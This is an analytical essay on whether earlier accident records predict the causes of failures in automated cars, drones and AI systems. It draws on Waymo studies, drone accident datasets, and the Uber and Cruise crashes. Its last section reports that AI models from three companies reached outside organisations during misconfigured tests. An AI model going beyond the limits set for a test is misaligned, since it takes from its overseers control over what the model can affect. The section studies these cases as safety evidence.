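A 2022 follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, supplied a better comparison for the responder role. It modeled a driver who is never impaired and always watches the developing conflict, a standard no real person meets all the time. The modeled driver began each conflict at the same speed and position as the Waymo car, so that only the emergency response differed.

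They used the 16 responder cases in which the Waymo car had needed to brake or steer hard:

| | Waymo's software | Model of an attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be luck. The injury figures are stronger evidence, since the software left less than half as much injury risk as the model did, and the researchers report that it did better in every case. An attentive human, as modeled, would have avoided 10 of the 16 fatal crashes, so much of the software's advantage over the original drivers could come from paying attention. IIHS also treats perception as the most certain benefit of automation.

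The comparison starts only once a conflict has begun, so it can't show whether a careful human would have got into fewer or more conflicts than the software. Scanlon and colleagues (2026) published the study through SAE, an engineering society, but its figures are the same as before, so it adds no evidence about newer versions of the software.

### Crashes that human drivers never had

The survey, the IIHS estimate, the scenario catalogues and Waymo's replays all start from human drivers' crashes. They can show how an automated car might handle those crashes, but not how many new crashes it would cause. The 2021 Waymo study acknowledges this and warns against treating its results as a full estimate of the effect on safety.

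Tests based on human drivers' crashes could still reveal some causes that are new to automated driving. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had trouble identifying her, failed to predict that she would cross its path, and then failed to make the right evasive manoeuvre. Human drivers don't make quite that series of mistakes, but they often hit pedestrians crossing the road, so recreating those crashes in tests might have exposed the fault before the Arizona crash.

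Replays are much less likely to reveal a fault when the situation is new. For example, an automated car might mistake a drifting plastic bag for a solid object and brake hard on a clear road, causing the lorry behind to run into it. Human drivers seldom brake for plastic bags, so a catalogue of their crashes would probably have no such case. In Waymo's replays, the software took the place of the struck car in three rear-end collisions, but the researchers had labelled the vehicle behind as the initiator each time. None of the 72 crashes tested whether the software would brake without good reason.

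Recordings of ordinary driving are better for finding this kind of fault, because they include bags, shadows and steam that human drivers pass without trouble. Waymo (2020) describes running its software on large numbers of recorded drives, alongside hazard analysis and tests on public roads. The company also considers adding every collision it observes to its larger catalogue of thousands of scenarios. These additions help prevent similar crashes, but only after a first one has happened on a road or in a simulator.

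## Accident records of autonomous systems in service

Drones, driverless taxis and AI software have been in use long enough to have accident records. Analysts can use these records to check which causes carried over from older systems, which changed form and which are new. But the records cover a short period, and many come from operators rather than independent investigators.

### Drones and airliners

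Drones probably offer the best comparison with an older industry, because aviation has good records. Most drones are only partly autonomous, since a pilot on the ground either flies them or supervises the autopilot.

*Exploring Civil Drone Accidents and Incidents to Help Prevent Potential Air Disasters* (Wild, Murray and Baxter, 2016) compared 152 civil drone accidents and incidents from 2006 to 2015 with ten years of European data on commercial aviation. Equipment problems accounted for 64 percent of the drone events, while human factors accounted for 75 percent of the airline events. Just under a third of the drone cases involved a lost communication link between pilot and aircraft. Airline pilots don't need a radio link to control the aircraft, so airline records could not have been used to predict how often drones would lose theirs.

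These percentages are shares of each group's events, not rates. For example, if drones had 64 equipment failures and 30 human errors per 100,000 flights, and airliners had 1 and 3, human error would account for 32 percent of drone events and 75 percent of airliner events. It would still be ten times as frequent on drone flights. Wild, Murray and Baxter warn against concluding that human factors don't matter for drones. They point out that large airliners are required to have triple-redundant systems and drones are not.

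They collected every public case they could find, at a time when drone operators did not have to report. Accidents made up 26 percent of the drone events, close to the airline proportion, which they took as a good sign that the sample was random. This is weak evidence, because two samples can contain the same proportion of accidents even if one omits most of the pilots' mistakes. Wild, Gavin and colleagues, in *A Post-Accident Analysis of Civil Remotely-Piloted Aircraft System Accidents and Incidents*, also analysed 152 drone events from 2006 to 2015. These are probably the same events, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

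The percentages are also likely to change as the technology matures. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025) predicts that human factors will contribute to more drone accidents over time, as they did in crewed aviation, where mechanical and technical faults once caused 80 percent of accidents. The share could rise without pilots making any more mistakes. For example, if equipment failures cause 64 of 100 drone accidents and human errors cause the other 36, preventing three-quarters of the equipment failures would leave 52 accidents and raise the share due to human error from 36 to 69 percent. A designer who relies on percentages from a young industry may therefore set the wrong priorities a few years later, even if the list of causes is still correct.

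### Old errors in a new position

The same 2025 study examined 290 Australian drone reports from 2008 to 2019 and found that human factors were a leading cause in 100 of them. One researcher coded those 100 with HFACS and identified 75 unsafe acts. Perceptual errors made up 22 of these (29 percent), compared with about 6 percent of unsafe acts in Australian powered aircraft generally. All but one of the 22 were misjudged distances, as when a drone's propeller struck a tree.

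Misjudged distance is one cause that changed form between crewed aircraft and drones. Pilots in cockpits misjudge distances too, so a drone designer could have found the problem in older aviation reports. But the designer would have greatly underestimated it, because a drone pilot has to judge from the ground the gap between a tree and a small, distant aircraft.

In another of the Australian cases, operators planning a flight off a beach in New South Wales selected coordinates in the northern hemisphere, an error navigators have long made. When the drone lost its link to the pilot, it automatically flew towards the wrong location, and the operators never recovered it. A crew on board could have noticed that they were heading the wrong way.

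Some errors recur across domains almost unchanged. *An Examination of UAS Incidents* (Sun and Hubbard, 2025) describes a drone pilot filming a water tower who had permission to fly up to 100 feet, took the limit to be in metres, and climbed to 158 feet. The team that lost the Mars Climate Orbiter also confused two systems of units, although in that case a software file contained the wrong ones. "Confusion between units" describes both events and is specific enough for a designer to act on, for example by making the drone's controller and the permission system use the same unit.

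### Five sets of drone records

The causes identified in drone reports differ considerably from one collection to another. The Australian study assigned none of its 100 human-factor reports to the supervisory or organisational levels of HFACS. It attributes this to the many small companies whose owner also flies the drone. That may be right, but pilots wrote 96.6 percent of the 290 reports themselves, and investigators had examined only ten. Pilots reporting their own accidents are unlikely to mention supervisory or organisational causes, such as the company's training budget.

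The study's total of 100 occurrences attributed to human factors also includes 15 bird strikes and 9 cases of wind, which HFACS treats as preconditions for unsafe acts. Without them, human factors would account for 76 of the 290 occurrences, or 26 percent instead of 34.

Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Over a decade of UAV incidents*, used reports from nine accident investigation organisations on 77 accidents and mishaps involving medium or large drones. They found a human factor in 42 (55 percent), and causes at every level of HFACS, including supervision and the organisation. Decision errors were prominent and were associated with the technology and the operator's state of mind. In the Australian reports, only 9 of the 100 human-factor cases were decision errors. The difference could arise because larger drones tend to belong to larger organisations, or because professional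 investigators look for organisational causes.

El Safany and Bromfield (2025), in *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, analysed British reports from April 2015 to July 2021. Design and manufacturing errors were the most common cause, at 34 percent. This result depends partly on their definition of a cause as the first event in each sequence, with every later event counted as a contributory factor. That definition favours faults present before take-off. For example, a pilot's poor response to a faulty motor would count only as a contributory factor.

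Their definition of loss of control was also very broad, covering any unintended departure from the intended flight path. By that definition, 60 of the 64 accidents (94 percent) were losses of control. They cite another report in which the share was 36 percent. The two sources covered different accidents, but the broad definition probably explains much of the gap.

The British data also lack a measure of exposure, such as the number of flights. Operators with less than 20 hours' experience on the type of drone had 62 percent of the accidents, but if they also made 62 percent of the flights, inexperience did not add to the risk. El Safany and Bromfield also report that accidents fell from 24 in 2019 to 8 in 2021, after new regulations came into force in June 2019. The regulations may explain only part of this fall, because the 2021 data stop in July and the pandemic may have reduced flying.

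Sun and Hubbard studied reports that licensed American drone pilots had sent to NASA's confidential reporting scheme. Of 112 incidents in controlled or special-use airspace, 95 were airspace violations. In uncontrolled airspace, 20 of the 38 incidents involved equipment problems, such as a failed battery or a lost satellite signal, and these led to 10 crashes or runaway drones. More rules apply in controlled airspace, and pilots have a reason to report breaking them, because a prompt report can protect a pilot from a penalty for an unintentional violation.

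| Records | Main finding |
|---|---|
| 152 events from public databases, 2006–2015 | Equipment problems in 64% |
| 290 Australian reports, nearly all by the pilots | Human factors a leading cause in 34% |
| 64 British investigation reports | Design or manufacturing errors the cause in 34% |
| 77 investigated events with medium or large drones | A human factor in 55% |
| 150 reports from licensed American pilots | Airspace violations in most cases within controlled or special-use airspace |

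A manufacturer that had only one of these collections might decide to improve its motors, its pilot training or its maps, depending on which one it had. Some of the differences between the collections are real, because the drones and their operators differed. But the differences mean that even a young industry's own records may not give a reliable ranking of accident causes.

Newer records have some of the same weaknesses. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch publishes short accounts of occurrences it has not investigated in depth, and warns that it can't assure the accuracy of those from April and May 2026 (AAIB, 2026). In one of them, a Tekever AR3 drone took off vertically in Wales on 9 April and stalled as it switched to wing-borne flight. Stalling is among the oldest causes of aircraft accidents, but very few crewed aircraft make this switch, so older records would contain little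 information about when the danger is greatest.

### What drone pilots catch

None of these collections shows how often a pilot prevented an accident. *Avoiding automation surprise*, by Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, provides a little evidence from interviews with nine pilots of medium or large drones. Each described one automated flight in which the pilot chose to step in and one in which the system prompted the pilot to do so. None of the events ended badly.

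| Why the pilot chose to step in | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Bad weather ahead | 3 |
| A developing fault that the system had not yet reported | 3 |
| A mistake in what someone had entered | 2 |
| Other aircraft | 1 |

In three of the nine cases, the pilot noticed a fault before the automation reported it. The sample is far too small to estimate how often this happens, and the pilots chose which events to describe. A fully autonomous drone would need some other way to catch such faults. The events in which the system prompted the pilot were mostly equipment failures, four of them in the sensors that measure airspeed and altitude. Sensor failures also occur in crewed aircraft and played a part in both 737 MAX crashes.

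### The Tempe collision

Driverless cars have had fewer accidents than drones, but official investigators have examined some of the car accidents closely. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues used the collision to compare eight methods of accident analysis in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*.

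They recommended AcciMap, partly because it covered six of the seven principles of accident causation they took from Rasmussen. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because Rasmussen also devised AcciMap. They did the ratings themselves and found little or no evidence about the reliability and validity of most of the methods, so their comparison is better evidence of how much each method covers than of how accurate it is.

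Their AcciMap contains 19 people and organisations and 39 decisions, actions and events. Stanton and colleagues note that several of these match factors which other researchers had found in lorry crashes:

| Factor known from lorry crashes | At Tempe |
|---|---|
| Inadequate regulation | No technical standards for designing or testing automated cars |
| Work schedule | The operator worked alone on eight-hour shifts |
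| Distraction in the vehicle | The operator had a display to watch |
| Alcohol or drugs | The pedestrian had taken methamphetamine and marijuana |

The first two are familiar organisational factors that Uber could have learned about from any haulage company. They are also so broad that finding them in both places is only weak evidence that the accidents were alike.

Distraction is a familiar cause too, but here it took a different form. Uber had asked the operator to watch the automation and record anything unusual on a tablet, while staying ready to take control. Police alleged that she was also streaming a television programme on her phone, which she denied. They counted her looking down 204 times in 11.8 miles. She looked up about half a second before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph and was less than 9 metres from the pedestrian. Uber could have learned from lorry crashes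 that drivers look away from the road, but not how much more often they do so when software is driving and nothing has gone wrong for weeks.

The new factors were in Uber's software, which identified the pedestrian only on the third attempt. The federal investigation found that the software's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Records of crashes by human drivers could have given Uber test cases, but they contained no examples of this software fault.

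The decision by Uber's engineers to disable the car's built-in emergency braking is harder to classify. They disabled it because it could make the ride erratic when it reacted to obstacles that weren't there. Nobody could have made that decision in a car without automation, yet the engineer on the invented freighter silenced his alarm for much the same reason. In both cases, a safeguard that had reacted too often to nothing was not working when it was needed. Described that way, the cause is an old one, and it is specific enough to be useful. Any company can list the safeguards its staff have switched off because of false detections and check what now does the job of each one. At Uber, that would have been a single operator with a tablet, because the company had recently stopped putting two people in each car.

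Stanton and colleagues worked from a preliminary official report and press coverage, so they probably missed some of what happened inside Uber and its software. Their analysis still suggests that older accident records would have prompted useful questions about how the company organised its tests, but few about what its software could not recognise.

### American crash reports and their limits

Most crashes of automated cars get far less attention than the Tempe crash did. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a system that assists with both steering and speed, was in use during the 30 seconds before impact. In 2025 it relaxed the rules, extending the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and exempting some minor crashes.

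The reports are more complete than anything drone operators have to file, but they have several limits as evidence about causes:

- They mainly record what happened, such as which part of the car was hit, and not why.
- They don't include the number of miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.
- Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of a crash as confidential business information.
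- Human drivers don't report most minor bumps, so a simple count makes automated cars look worse than they are.

The 2025 change also complicates the study of trends, because if a fleet reports fewer crashes after June 2025, part of the drop may come from the new threshold.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

A crash in San Francisco shows both what older data could have suggested and what a crash report can leave out. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

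Much of this sequence had happened before with human drivers. One car sometimes throws a pedestrian in front of another, and drivers have dragged people under their cars without realising it. An engineer who had read about such cases could have asked how the taxi would check that nobody was underneath before it moved again. Crash statistics would have been less useful, because these cases are rare and many involve drivers fleeing the scene, a motive that doesn't apply to a driverless taxi.

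The reason the car moved was new. Cruise had designed it to pull over after a collision because doing so is usually safe. In STPA's terms, "pull over" was a command that became unsafe in one situation. Analysts using STPA would have asked when pulling over could cause harm. To reach the right answer, they would also have had to think of a person under the car, which human crash reports could have helped them do.

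Precedents for an accident are easy to find once people know how it happened, so these don't prove that engineers reading the older reports would have listed the hazard beforehand.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. A researcher relying on the first report would have coded the event as an ordinary collision with a pedestrian and left an important new cause out of the data.

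### Waymo's crash rates and recalls

Waymo's fleet is now large enough for a direct comparison with human drivers. In a 2025 paper, Waymo researchers compared the fleet's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places and on similar roads. They took Waymo's crash data from reports to NHTSA and its mileage from the company.

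They found significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The biggest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). They found no significant increase in any of their 11 crash types.

This is much stronger evidence than the replays of fatal crashes described earlier, because the software had to deal with whatever happened on the road, including situations that no human crash record contains. It has two main weaknesses. Waymo employs the researchers and supplies the mileage figures, though others can check the crash reports. The mileage is also too low to draw much of a conclusion about deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect average drivers to have fewer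 than one death in 56.7 million miles.

A lower crash rate also changes the mix of crashes. Suppose human drivers have 30 injury crashes at junctions and 70 of other kinds over a certain distance. If automated cars avoid 96 percent of the junction crashes and 70 percent of the others, about 1 junction crash and 21 others remain over the same distance. The share at junctions falls from 30 percent to about 5 percent. A developer who kept testing in proportion to human crashes would put far too much effort into junctions, even though all the types of crash had occurred before.

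Waymo's recalls, which are usually software updates, provide more detail about individual causes. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted how a vehicle in that position would move, and Waymo recalled its fleet to correct the error.

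Cars that run the same software have the same faults, so an accident cause can recur far more exactly in a fleet than among human drivers. The result is a common-cause failure across hundreds of vehicles. Human drivers also misjudge towed vehicles, but one driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver likely to repeat it within minutes. Shared software also has an advantage, because a single correction reaches every car, which isn't possible with human drivers.

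Corrections don't always work the first time, however. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations after Waymo had updated its software, and in December the company announced a recall. Human drivers commit the same violation, usually because they are impatient or not paying attention. Waymo could therefore have used statistics on human drivers to choose which situation to test, but not to learn why its software would fail in it.

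### AI incident databases

Driving software has a well-defined job, but the AI Incident Database covers systems as varied as hiring tools and chatbots. Its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, took aviation as its model. The database was intended to help developers repeat fewer failures by letting them look up earlier ones.

Volunteers and editors collect press reports about each incident, which analysts can use to classify it. One of the database's classification schemes records the system's purpose, the techniques it used and the technical failure that led to the harm. News stories rarely contain enough detail to establish the technical failure, so the scheme separates known causes from possible ones. A count that includes both is partly based on analysts' informed guesses. If many analysts suspect biased training data whenever a system treats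 people unequally, biased training data will appear to be a recurring cause.

The database also has no exposure data. Nobody knows how many times people used each kind of system without harm, so a rising number of incidents could result from worse systems, more use or more journalists writing about AI. No published study seems to have measured whether consulting the database reduces repeated failures.

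One well-known failure suggests that publicity alone doesn't prevent recurrence. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers for submitting a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Newspapers around the world reported the case. By the end of 2025, a public list kept by legal researcher Damien Charlotin contained several hundred cases from many countries in which courts had dealt with invented material of this kind.

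The same cause recurred: someone used a chatbot for research without checking that the sources existed. Lawyers' use of chatbots grew enormously in those years, so the rate per document may have fallen even as the number of cases rose. A catalogue can prevent repetition only if it reaches people who can act on it, and a database for developers might never reach the users who repeated this mistake.

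### Tests that reached outside organisations

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI models had reached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. These disclosures are useful evidence on recurrence because the companies develop their models separately, yet all three had broadly the same problem, a test that was less isolated from the outside world than the people running it believed.

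The same problem occurred without AI in November 1979, when American warning centres displayed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. The machines and consequences were completely different, but in both cases people had relied on a test being isolated from the real world when it was not. An engineer planning an AI test could have learned from the 1979 event to ask what evidence, apart from the intended configuration, shows that the test can't affect anything outside it.

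Three companies are too few to show how common the problem is, and their cases may not be independent. If one company's disclosure led the others to search their own records, the cases would come to light close together even if their causes were unrelated. The count would also leave out companies that did not look or did not publish what they found. The mistakes themselves may differ despite the shared description. One company might have entered a wrong network setting while another misunderstood what an outside contractor had set up, and those would need different remedies.

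The disclosures also lack a comparison group. Companies would have to publish how many tests they ran, how many were misconfigured, and in how many of those a model went beyond its intended limits. If misconfigured tests are common but models rarely reach anyone outside, the models' behaviour matters as much as the configuration. Companies should concentrate on checking configurations if models reach outsiders in nearly every misconfigured test. Comparing the figures from before and after the first disclosure would also help measure whether one company's account of a failure helps another avoid it, a measure the AI Incident Database has never had.
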